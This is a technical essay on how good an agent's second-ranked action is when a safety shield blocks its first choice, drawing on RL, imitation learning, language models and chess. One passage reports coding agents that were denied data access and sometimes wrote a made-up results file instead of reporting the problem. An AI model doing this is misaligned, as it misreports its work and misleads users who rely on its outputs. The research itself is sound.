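Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in two games. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions, and "descend" works only on a staircase, after the player has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. MiniHack Corridor-5 has 11 actions, including opening a door, which works only when the agent is next to a closed one. They compared agents that could try invalid actions with agents whose invalid actions were masked throughout training.

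In Craftax states where descending was possible, the unmasked agent's probability of doing so fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. In MiniHack, the probability of opening a door when there was one to open fell from 9% to below 0.1%. For the masked agents, both probabilities stayed at roughly 50% to 100%.

The unmasked Craftax agent recovered from this suppression once it reached staircases often enough to relearn the value of descending, but its probability of descending was below 1% for more than 100 million frames. After a billion frames, the strongest type of network scored 43.9 without masking and 45.6 with it, so most of the damage occurred before the recovery.

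A fixed policy cannot recover this way. Suppose the robot never encountered a closed crossing during training. Waiting was always worse than crossing, so training lowered the logit for waiting, directly at this crossing and through shared features at similar ones. When a shield later blocks crossing, waiting becomes the best action for the first time, but the network receives the same input, so its logits don't change.

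Suppression changes the runner-up only if it affects the alternatives unequally, and there is good reason to expect that it does. Suppose the detour was sometimes useful on other streets, while waiting was never useful anywhere. If the two actions started with equal logits and training lowered waiting's by 5 and the detour's by 2, the robot would be $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely to take the detour as to wait. When the block lasts one step, following that ranking leaves it 3 worse off. The ranking reflects how useful each action was in the rest of training more than how useful it is at a closed crossing.

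The experiments support the mechanism but don't measure this loss. They track the probability of one necessary action in states where it is valid. They don't show which action ranked second or what happens when the first is blocked.

Agents trained with a mask have a different weakness, because they can give high probabilities to actions the mask always blocked. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the Craftax agents' score fell to −0.9. The probability of descending was around 30% to 50% even in states where it was impossible, because the mask had prevented training from lowering it there. The same problem can arise if an engineer trains a policy behind one shield and runs it behind another. The new shield may allow an action that the old one always blocked in some state, and a high logit for that action isn't evidence that it is good in that state.

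Training the network to also predict which actions are valid fixed the collapse. With masks based on these predictions, the strongest type of network scored 43.2. The predictions improve the choice of substitute only by removing useless actions, and they don't rank the remaining actions by value.

### Training a ranking

A method designed to rank actions might seem to solve the problem. Lin and Zhou (2019), in *Ranking Policy Gradient*, replace Q-values with scores $\lambda(s,a)$ that determine the order of the actions. The probability that action $i$ ranks above action $j$ is

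$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}}{1 + e^{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}}$$

and the policy's probability of choosing an action is the product of its probabilities of beating each of the others. But the stated requirement for the optimal scores covers only the first place:

$$\arg\max_a \lambda(s,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Lin and Zhou add that the sizes of the scores are not estimates of returns.

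When the agent takes an action, the training update widens the gap between that action's score and every other score, in proportion to the total reward. If there are four actions and their scores can change independently, the taken action's score rises three times as much as each of the others falls. The other actions keep their order, so the agent learns about that order only by taking them. In the version that learns from stored experience, the agent imitates only its near-optimal runs, which seldom contain the alternatives.

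For the robot at the crossing, scores of 4 for crossing, 3 for parking, 2 for the detour and 1 for waiting would meet the requirement. If a shield then blocked crossing for one step, the robot would park, with a regret of 7.

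## What the leftover probabilities mean in imitation-trained policies and language models

Some policies learn without any reward. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy demonstrations, such as recordings of people driving. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded situation as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

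$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $D$ is the set of recorded state-action pairs. If the policy is a table with separate probabilities for each state, the best solution is a ratio of counts, as *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) explains:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\text{number of times demonstrators took } a \text{ in } s}{\text{number of times demonstrators were in } s}$$

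The probabilities record how often people chose each action, so they indicate an action's value only to the extent that people choose better actions more often.

### When a common mistake ranks second

Suppose 100 drivers pass through a junction on the way to the same place:

| Action | Share of drivers | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 90% | 10 |
| Turn right by mistake | 8% | 1 |
| Take a slow, safe route | 2% | 7 |

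A cloned policy that always takes its first choice drives better than the people it copied, because it always turns left. If a shield blocks the left turn, the policy always turns right, a mistake that only 8% of the drivers made, and its regret is 6. Sampling from the renormalised probabilities isn't much better, because the policy still turns right 80% of the time, for an expected regret of 4.8.

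*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that behavioural cloning assumes the expert acts optimally. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that human demonstrations inevitably contain mistakes, so it distinguishes the policy people want to convey from the noisy one they actually follow, which is the one cloning fits.

The demonstrations also don't show what the 90 drivers who turned left would have done if the left turn had been closed. If they all knew the area and would have taken the slow route, 92% of drivers would take it when the turn is closed. The leftover probabilities describe only the ten drivers who didn't turn left when the turn was open, eight of whom were lost.

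More recordings of normal days wouldn't help. At the junction, they would only establish more precisely that 8% of drivers turn right. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* bounds how much less reward a tabular clone earns than the expert, and once there are enough demonstrations, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to their number. But the bound applies to a clone that runs without a shield.

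Frequencies would track value if demonstrators chose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, like an ideal policy trained with an entropy bonus. Shares of 8% and 2% would then mean that turning right is worth $\tau \log 4 \approx 1.4\tau$ more than the slow route. This assumption may be a fair approximation where people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but it fails where many people misread the same sign.

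### One answer for each situation

Many datasets contain only one demonstration of each situation, because a camera never records the same image twice. The ratio of counts is then 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for every other action, so the alternatives are tied. A network still ranks them, but that ranking must come from something other than the counts.

One training step on state $s$ changes the logits as a policy-gradient update would if the demonstrated action had an advantage of 1. If the logits could change independently, small steps would bring the other actions' logits closer together without reordering them, so their order would still depend on the network's random starting weights.

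Any useful information about the alternatives therefore comes from other situations. If the logits are a linear function of shared features $\phi$, a step on another state $s'$, where the demonstrator took $a'$, changes the logits in $s$ by

$$\Delta z_a(s) = \eta\,\phi(s)^\top\phi(s')\left[\mathbb{1}(a = a') - \pi(a \mid s')\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a = a')$ is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others. An alternative tends to rank high in $s$ if demonstrators took it in states with similar features.

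Suppose the delivery robot learned from people who crossed when the road was clear and waited when a car was coming. The two scenes look alike, so waiting probably ranks second at a clear crossing, which is a sensible fallback. But if people often parked on a similar-looking street because a customer lived there, parking could rank second instead, and its regret would be 7 if the first choice were blocked for one step.

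A designer can get better evidence by demonstrating what to do when the first choice is unavailable. *Physical AI* describes interactive imitation, in which an expert supplies actions for the states the learned policy reaches. If the demonstrations include closed crossings and the robot's state records the closure, the policy can learn to rank waiting first at a closed crossing.

### Calibration of the first choice

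The usual calibration test covers only a policy's first choice, so passing it doesn't show that the probabilities of the other actions are reliable. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) explains that, among cases where a calibrated model has 0.6 confidence in its top prediction, that prediction is correct 60% of the time. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls this the most common form of calibration.

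Suppose a policy gives probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% to left, right and the slow route at 1,000 similar junctions. Demonstrators turn left at 900 of them, turn right at 20 and take the slow route at 80. The policy passes the test perfectly, even though it ranks its other two actions in the wrong order. It would pass just as well no matter how the other 100 cases were split between right and the slow route.

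Classwise calibration tests each action's probability separately and would detect this error, but it can miss errors that cancel out across groups of cases. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a classifier gives each of two classes a probability of 0.3 in a group of ten cases, although one class occurs four times and the other twice. The classifier passes the classwise test because other groups contain opposite errors.

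Improving calibration for the first choice doesn't necessarily improve it for the others. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites work in which temperature scaling calibrated the top label better than vector scaling did, but calibrated individual classes worse. Temperature scaling divides all of a finished model's logits by the same positive number, so their order stays the same. Vector scaling can change the order because it adjusts each class's logit separately.

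Even a fully calibrated driving policy's probabilities would only match how often drivers take each action, not how well that action would work if the first choice were blocked. If drivers turn right by mistake 8% of the time, a calibrated policy gives the right turn a probability of 8%.

### Second-ranked tokens and second-ranked actions

Large language models start as imitators of text. At each step, the model outputs a logit for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as *DoubtLess* (2026) sets out:

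$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A robot policy with four actions has one logit for each, but a language model can word the same action in many ways, and each wording gets only part of that action's probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability although they mean the same thing.

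Suppose an assistant has to deal with a full disk, and its possible responses have these probabilities:

| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Delete the logs | 40% |
| Compress the logs | 25% |
| Ask the user | 15% |
| Check with the user | 12% |
| Get the user's approval | 8% |

If a filter blocks deletion, the second-ranked response is to compress the logs. But the last three responses are all the same action, consulting the user, and their probabilities total 35%, so the second-ranked action is to consult the user.

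According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this competition can't change the model's top choice if the total probability of all unlisted wordings is smaller than the gap between the two most likely listed answers. The same reasoning applies one rank down. If a program compared only "Compress the logs" with "Ask the user", the gap would be 10 points and the unlisted ways of consulting the user would total 20, enough to reverse the order.

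Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition by dividing each answer's probability by how likely that wording is in that kind of task. If "Compress the logs" has a probability of 25% but normally has 10%, and "Ask the user" has 15% but normally has 3%, the ratios are 2.5 and 5, so asking ranks higher. The method improved results for all the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tested on a variety of multiple-choice datasets. However, it corrects only for wording, and an action that people often describe can still be a bad one.

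### Good answers behind lower-ranked tokens

Lower-ranked tokens can lead to better answers than the first choice. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) started responses with tokens that the model ranked below its first choice. These responses frequently contained step-by-step reasoning that ordinary decoding didn't produce. The model also tended to be more confident in its final answer when the response contained such reasoning. That confidence is a better guide than the first token's rank, but it is available only after the model has written the response.

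Later work on reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained on problems with checkable answers, one with a method called DAPO and one called SimpleRL. At positions where training had clearly changed the probabilities, the trained model's first choice was among the original model's top three tokens over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. It was the original model's first choice only about 30% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore came from promoting tokens that the original model had ranked second or third.

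A plausible token isn't necessarily a safe substitute. Replacing an average of 29 tokens per response from the SimpleRL model with ones sampled from the original model lowered its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 25.5% to below 8.3%, about the original model's level. Most of the replacements looked reasonable, and some seemed interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. The experiment didn't use SimpleRL's own second choices, which might have lowered accuracy less.

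### How reinforcement learning shrinks the alternatives

Reinforcement learning often reduces a language model's entropy until its first choice has almost all the probability, which researchers call entropy collapse. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven open models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no penalty for moving away from the original model. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual improvement. Entropy then kept falling towards zero.

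*What Broke & Why* (2026) reported that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If those figures use natural logarithms and only two tokens are plausible, the second token's probability falls from about 4.7% to 1.3%. Real averages combine many near-certain tokens with a few uncertain ones, so the alternatives may remain much more likely than this at some positions.

Training a model to follow instructions has a similar effect. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 by their branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy per token. The search agent's entropies would give branching factors of about 1.21 and 1.07. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that instruction training sharply concentrates probability early in a response,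 where a different token can change the whole approach.

Smaller probabilities can still be in the right order. But training can make probabilities less informative about quality. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before reinforcement learning, the model generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Training raised both and narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed more when entropy was deliberately lowered, and less when an entropy bonus was added.

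Entropy collapse can be avoided. Switching on an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level restored entropy, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was higher than without the bonus. Raising one limit on the size of upward updates from 0.2 to 0.28 also prevented collapse. So two models with similar scores can have very different leftover probabilities, depending on their training settings.

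At most positions, reinforcement learning hardly changes how a language model ranks possible next tokens. The Qwen Pilot Team found almost no difference between the original and trained probabilities at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and 98% for SimpleRL. The second-ranked token at those positions still mostly reflects the model's earlier training on text.

Normal use may never test that runner-up, because programs often discard unlikely tokens before sampling. *DoubtLess* lists Qwen3's recommended settings for reasoning, which include keeping only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If the most likely token alone has a probability of 96%, the program discards all the others.

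### A blocked tool call changes the input

A block doesn't change the robot's ranking, but it can change a language-model agent's. Such an agent acts by writing tool calls, such as a command to read a file, and if a call fails or a filter refuses it, the surrounding program adds the call and an error message to the conversation. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes this as

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

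where $C_t$ is the text the model has received so far, $a_t$ is the failed call, $o_t$ is the error message and $\oplus$ means appending. The model then chooses its next action from $\pi(\cdot \mid C_{t+1})$. The model's weights are fixed, but the action that ranked second under $C_t$ may rank anywhere under $C_{t+1}$.

The new text can even make the model more likely to repeat the call that just failed. Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on four candidate calls in each situation. The average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure. Most of the increase came from the call appearing in the conversation, since models tend to copy text they have just received. Rewording the error message had little effect.

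Deleting the failed attempt restores the old context, but a model that always takes its first choice will then make the same call again. In 24 tasks with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, deleting failures raised exact repeats from 31% of failed actions to 80%. Keeping the failures but preventing the model from writing the same call again reduced repeats to 8%, but the model still solved only 42% of the tasks, the same as before. Gumaan didn't combine the old context with a ban on the failed call, which would have tested the model's original second choice.

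How an error is presented also affects larger models. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For errors that the agent can't fix, such as a denied permission, they counted stopping and telling the user as the correct response. Llama-3.3-70B did this 95% of the time when the error appeared in the usual place. The figure was 2% when the program deleted the failed call and described it in a note with the user's request, and 100% when the program kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message.

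They also ran a coding agent on six tasks in which a data service refused access. With the ordinary error message, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%. In 33% and 50% of runs respectively, the agent wrote a results file anyway, which it must have made up because it had no data. With an added note that retrying wouldn't help and that the agent should tell the user, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. That is a large change for one added note, though the sample is small.

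Explaining a refusal can also help an agent complete the original action properly. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked tool calls against formal rules in simulated customer-service tasks with five Qwen models. After a bare refusal, the agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 5.5% of the refused actions. When the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, this rose to 9.1%. Both figures are low partly because the rules prohibited some of the refused actions outright.

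## Experiments that test the second choice directly

The most direct test of an agent's second choices is to make the agent take them and measure how its score changes. Korkmaz (2021) did this with agents that play Atari games in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*. In some fraction of the states in each episode, the agent had to take the action with the second-highest Q-value, and in the other states it took its first choice.

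She compared two agents and averaged each result over 10 episodes. One was an ordinary Double DQN. The other was a Double DQN trained to resist adversarial inputs, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice, calculated to make the network choose a different action. The measure was the performance drop:

$$P = \frac{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{forced}}}{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{min}}}$$

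Here $\text{Score}_{\text{clean}}$ is the agent's score without interference, $\text{Score}_{\text{forced}}$ is its score with the forced actions, and $\text{Score}_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest possible score in the game. If forcing lowers an agent's score from 1,000 to 700 and the minimum is 0, the drop is 0.3.

Both agents did worse as they were forced to take their second choice in a larger fraction of states, but the adversarially trained agent's score dropped more. In the game BankHeist, the ordinary agent kept at least 45% of its usual score even when it had to take its second choice in a large fraction of states. Korkmaz concluded that the ordinary agent had better value estimates for the actions below its first choice.

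Her explanation, which she offers as a hypothesis, is that adversarial training protects the first rank at the expense of the others. The method adds a penalty to the usual Q-learning loss:

$$R = \sum_s \max_{\hat s \text{ near } s}\left[\max_{a \ne a^*} Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*)\right]$$

where $a^*$ is the first choice in the original state $s$ and $\hat s$ is a slightly altered version of that state. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the value of the first choice or by lowering the value of its strongest rival, whether or not the new values are accurate.

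### Why a large drop doesn't prove a bad ranking

A forced second choice can be costly because the agent ranked the alternatives badly, or because every alternative was much worse than the first choice. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the agent's first and second choices, and let $b$ be the action that is truly the best of all those other than $a_1$. In true values, the loss from taking $a_2$ once is

$$Q(a_1) - Q(a_2) = \left[Q(a_1) - Q(b)\right] + \left[Q(b) - Q(a_2)\right]$$

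The first bracket is the loss that no substitute action could avoid. The second is the runner-up regret when the shield blocks only $a_1$, and only it depends on how well the agent ranked the alternatives.

| | First choice | Best alternative | Second choice | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents' performance would drop by the same amount, although the first ranks its alternatives perfectly and the second makes a serious mistake. The adversarially trained agent's larger drop could therefore mean that its way of playing leaves fewer good alternatives. For example, it might often reach positions where only one action avoids losing a life.

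### Second-ranked against worst-ranked

A later paper by the same author, *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026), makes this explanation less likely. Korkmaz also forced agents to take the action they ranked last. The loss from taking that action once includes the same unavoidable part as the loss from taking the second choice, so subtracting one from the other leaves the true difference between the two actions. If the ranking is right, the last-ranked action should do more harm.

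She summarises each experiment by the area under the curve of performance drop against the fraction of forced states, which is the average drop over all fractions from 0 to 1:

| Game | Ordinary agent, second-ranked | Ordinary agent, worst-ranked | Adversarially trained, second-ranked | Adversarially trained, worst-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
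| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

In all three games, the adversarially trained agent did better with its last choice than with its second. A lack of good alternatives wouldn't explain this, since the second choice should still be at least as good as the last.

The ordinary agent's second choice was clearly better than its last in BankHeist and RoadRunner. In Freeway the difference was only 0.009, about the size of the standard errors, so there is no good evidence that the second choice was better. The alternatives to the agent's first choice may have been about equally bad, or the agent may have ranked them poorly.

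In the adversarially trained agent, the last-ranked action was consistently less harmful than the second-ranked one. Korkmaz describes the agent's values for these actions as random, but a random order would make the two about equally harmful. The penalty may explain the difference, because it acts on whichever alternative currently has the highest value and so could push good alternatives below bad ones.

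A small example in the paper shows how this can happen. It has two states and three actions, and every action leads to the other state. The Q-function is linear, with one set of weights for each action. Under the paper's conditions, the true values in the first state could be 1 for action 1, 0.5 for action 3 and 0.4 for action 2. In the second state, actions 1 and 2 swap values, so action 2 is best.

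Suppose training raises the weights for actions 1 and 2 by 20% and lowers those for action 3 by 20%. The first state's values become 1.2 for action 1, 0.48 for action 2 and 0.40 for action 3. Action 1 still correctly ranks first, but action 2 now ranks above action 3 because it is the best action in the other state. If a shield blocked action 1 once, the agent would take action 2, with a regret of 0.1.

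With a discount factor of 0.9 and small enough input changes, these weights have a lower total loss than the exact ones, because they reduce the penalty by more than they increase the error. Korkmaz proves the general result in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*. The proof shows that the training loss can be lower for a wrong order than for the exact values, but not that training ends with such weights.

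The supplement also tests RADIAL, a different method of adversarial training. In RoadRunner, forcing the second-ranked action harmed the RADIAL agent much more than the ordinary one, while forcing the worst-ranked action harmed it less. The problem therefore isn't limited to one training method.

### Forcing the second choice many times

Korkmaz describes a test that matches the definition of a Q-value. The experimenter forces an action in one random state, lets the agent play normally afterwards, and checks whether lower-ranked actions cause larger drops in performance. But the results she reports come from forcing actions in many states of the same episode.

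This can change the order even when every Q-value is exact. Suppose that at each step at the crossing, a program forces the delivery robot to take its second choice, waiting, with probability $f$ and otherwise lets it cross. The robot's expected value is

$$V = 0.9fV + 10(1-f) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = \frac{10(1-f)}{1-0.9f}$$

If the program forces parking instead, the value is $10 - 8f$. With 0 as the minimum, the performance drops are:

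| Probability of a forced action ($f$) | Drop from waiting | Drop from parking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

At $f = 1$ the robot waits forever, which does more harm than parking, even though the robot is correct to rank parking last. A drop at a high fraction therefore reflects the effect of making the second choice permanent more than it reflects that choice's Q-value.

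At low fractions, forced actions are further apart, so the test is closer to a single deviation. Korkmaz reports a comparison for adversarially trained agents in which the worst-ranked action did less harm than the second-ranked one at every fraction, including the low ones, so repetition alone is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

She chose the forced states at random, whereas a shield intervenes where the first choice is dangerous. The ordinary agent's encouraging results in BankHeist therefore don't show how it would do with a shield.

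### Kendall's tau

Chess allows a larger test, because a strong program can score every legal move. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had the chess program Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from games on the website Lichess. They converted Stockfish's score for each move to an estimated chance of winning and treated that as the move's correct value.

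They then tested how well neural networks reproduced Stockfish's ranking, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It compares two rankings by looking at every pair of moves. With $n$ moves and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if half of the pairs agree. Suppose Stockfish ranks four moves A, B, C, D from best to worst. There are six pairs:

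| Network's ranking | Pairs in the same order | Tau | Network's choice if A is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 1 | B |
| A, B, D, C | 5 | 0.67 | B |
| A, C, B, D | 5 | 0.67 | C |
| B, A, C, D | 5 | 0.67 | B |
| A, D, C, B | 3 | 0 | D |

The last network always finds the best move, but it ranks the alternatives in reverse and would choose the worst move if A were blocked. The three networks with a tau of 0.67 each have one pair in the wrong order, but only one of them makes a mistake when A is blocked. Tau measures the quality of the whole ranking, so it is only indirect evidence about the second choice.

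Tau also ignores how much a mistake reduces the chance of winning. Swapping two moves with winning chances of 51% and 50% lowers tau as much as swapping moves with chances of 90% and 10%.

### Good first choices with poor rankings

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of target. The action-value network takes a position and one legal move as input and predicts Stockfish's value for that move. The state-value network predicts the value of a position, so a program using it to choose a move evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The behavioural cloning network learns only which move Stockfish ranks first.

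These are the results for networks with 9 million parameters trained on a million games, along with two variants of the action-value network:

| Network | Finds Stockfish's best move | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 63.0% | 0.259 |
| State-value | 58.5% | 0.215 |
| Behavioural cloning | 56.7% | 0.116 |
| Action-value, only two layers | 51.5% | 0.209 |
| Action-value, convolutional network | 37.6% | 0.171 |

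Among networks trained on action values, those with higher accuracy generally also have higher ranking quality. An earlier version of the paper shows the same pattern for larger networks, where increasing the size from 9 million to 270 million parameters raised accuracy from 64.2% to 69.4% and ranking quality (tau) from 0.269 to 0.300.

Higher first-choice accuracy no longer goes with better ranking when the training target changes. The convolutional network finds the best move much less often than the cloned network, but it ranks the moves better.

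Even the cloned network's tau of 0.116 may come largely from its first choices. The positions average about 29 legal moves. With 29 moves there are 406 pairs, 28 of which include the best move. A network that always put the best move first and ranked the rest at random would have an expected tau of $28/406 \approx 0.07$.

Part of the action-value network's advantage came from having more data, since each position provides one value for every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues therefore trained all three types of network on 40 million data points each. With equal data, the action-value and state-value networks played about equally well, with relative ratings of 252 and 264 and a margin of error of 22 for each, but the action-value network still had the higher tau. So two policies can play about equally well when they take their first choices and still differ in how well they rank the other moves.

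The cloned network was again the weakest player. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training it on Stockfish's full distribution over moves, instead of only the best move, would largely close the gap, but they didn't test this.

None of the tau values is high. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.259 means that about 63% of pairs of moves are in the right order, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Many of the errors may be harmless, because a player who is winning or losing heavily often has many moves of nearly equal value. In Stockfish's scores, every forced win also counts as a 100% chance of winning, however long it takes.

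Researchers could use the dataset to measure how much the errors matter. It contains Stockfish's value for every legal move in more than 60,000 test positions. In each position, they could remove a network's first choice and subtract the value of its second choice from the value of the best remaining move. This would give the runner-up regret for a single block, based on Stockfish's values, without playing any games.

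Ordinary agents have less to learn from than the action-value network, which was given a value for every legal move in its training positions. A Q-learning agent learns only from the result of the action it takes. Its situation is closer to the network's with *illegal* moves, which had no values in training. When Ruoss and colleagues removed the restriction to legal moves and let the network choose from all 1,968 possible moves, its highest-valued move was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions.

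The cloned network chose a legal move 99.5% of the time in the same test, because its training had lowered the probability of every move except the correct one. It therefore distinguished legal moves from illegal ones but ranked the legal ones poorly.

### How to test a substitute under a shield

A sound test would measure runner-up regret itself, in the states where the shield intervenes. With a simulator that can save and restore its exact state, an engineer could do this in four steps:

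1. Run the fixed policy with the shield on, and save the state whenever the shield blocks the first choice. The saved state has to include anything the shield remembers, such as a street closure.
2. Restore the state, force one allowed action, and let the policy continue with the shield still active. Record the total discounted reward.
3. Repeat this many times for every allowed action and average the results.
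4. Calculate the regret of the runner-up, of a random allowed action and of the fixed safe action.

The same simulations serve all three comparisons, since the expected regret of a uniformly random choice is the average regret of the allowed actions.

The engineer also needs a rule for later blocks. If the crossing is permanently closed and the system takes the runner-up at later blocks too, the regret of waiting is 6. If the system uses the fixed safe action at later blocks instead, the robot parks one step after waiting and gets $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, which reduces the regret to 4.2.

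To judge the ranking, the engineer should follow every forced action with the same rule. To decide which rule to install, it is better to run whole episodes under each rule. The rule also affects which blocked states the robot reaches, so the saved states should come from runs with each one.

Noise can make a good substitute look bad, because the highest average tends to overestimate the best action's true value. If three allowed actions are equally valuable and their averages have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, each action's estimated regret will average 0.85, although its true regret is 0. Splitting the simulations, as in double Q-learning, reduces this bias. Half are used to pick the best action, and the other half to measure its value and the substitute's, although this can make the estimated regret slightly too low.

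Measuring a small difference between two actions' returns takes many simulations. If single returns have a standard deviation of 10, estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.25 takes 3,200 runs of each action. Replaying the same random events for both actions, such as the same traffic, can reduce this number. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.9, 320 runs of each are enough. An engineer who needs only the average regret over many blocked states can use fewer runs per state.

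The results should include the accident rate and the spread of the regrets as well as the average, since a runner-up that is usually perfect may occasionally be disastrous. Grouping the states by how often the agent took the runner-up there during training would also help. If the runner-up's regret is lower than a random action's only in well-explored states, the system could take the runner-up in those states and the fixed safe action elsewhere.

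## Renormalising the policy over the allowed actions

Taking the runner-up relies only on how a policy orders its remaining actions. If the policy outputs probabilities, the system can also use their sizes, by renormalising them and drawing an action at random. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* gives the formula:

$$\pi_{\text{ok}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{ok}}(s,a)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{ok}}(s,b)$$

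Here $\mathbb{1}_{\text{ok}}(s,a)$ is 1 if the shield allows the action and 0 if it doesn't, so $Z(s)$ is the total probability that the original policy gives to allowed actions. If the shield blocks every action, the formula would divide by zero, so the agent follows a default policy instead.

Programs usually apply the mask to the logits. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes replacing each blocked action's logit with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, before the softmax. The blocked actions then have almost no probability, and the softmax rescales the others. For example, four equal logits give each action a probability of 25%, and blocking one raises the other three to 33%.

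Masking the logits also avoids a rounding problem. In 32-bit floating point, $10^{-50}$ rounds to zero, so if every allowed action were that unlikely, rescaling the stored probabilities would divide zero by zero. The program still has to check that at least one action is allowed, because if every logit is set to $-10^8$, the softmax makes all the forbidden actions equally likely.

### Two per cent of the probability

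Suppose the delivery robot has a softmax policy, and the shield blocks crossing:

| Action | Original probability | Renormalised probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 98% | 0% |
| Wait | 1.2% | 60% |
| Detour | 0.5% | 25% |
| Park | 0.3% | 15% |

The allowed actions had only 2% of the original probability between them, so renormalising multiplies each action's probability by 50. An operator who saw only the last column might conclude that the robot clearly preferred waiting, but that preference comes from differences of less than one percentage point in the original probabilities of actions that received little training.

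Small errors therefore matter much more after a block. Moving one percentage point from crossing to parking would hardly change the robot's normal behaviour, but when the shield blocked crossing, parking would become the most likely action, at 43%, with waiting at 40%. Renormalising also makes rare mistakes more frequent. If 0.1 percentage points of that 2% were on a terrible action, the robot would take it 5% of the time when crossing was blocked.

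Recording $Z(s)$ with each decision would make this visible. A value of 0.02 means that the robot is relying on a part of its policy that it seldom uses, though the alternatives may still be in the right order.

### Drawing at random or taking the largest

Renormalising multiplies every allowed action's probability by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. The most probable action is then the policy's original second choice. Renormalising leads to different behaviour only if the system samples its action from the new distribution.

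For a one-step block, the random draw's expected regret is $0.25 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 7 = 1.8$, since only the detour and parking have any regret. The table compares the two rules in this case and two others:

| Situation | Regret of a random draw | Regret of the largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| One-step block, order correct | 1.8 | 0 |
| One-step block, waiting and parking swapped | 4.95 | 7 |
| Permanent block, original probabilities | 2.1 | 6 |

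Drawing at random does better than taking the largest entry when the actions are ranked in the wrong order, but worse when the order is right. With these numbers and a one-step block, taking the largest entry is better unless there is at least a 47% chance that waiting and parking are swapped.

If the crossing is permanently closed, sampling an action from the renormalised policy at each step has a value of about 3.9, while always taking the most probable allowed action has a value of 0. The advantage comes from randomness rather than the policy's probabilities, since choosing uniformly at random has a value of 3.8.

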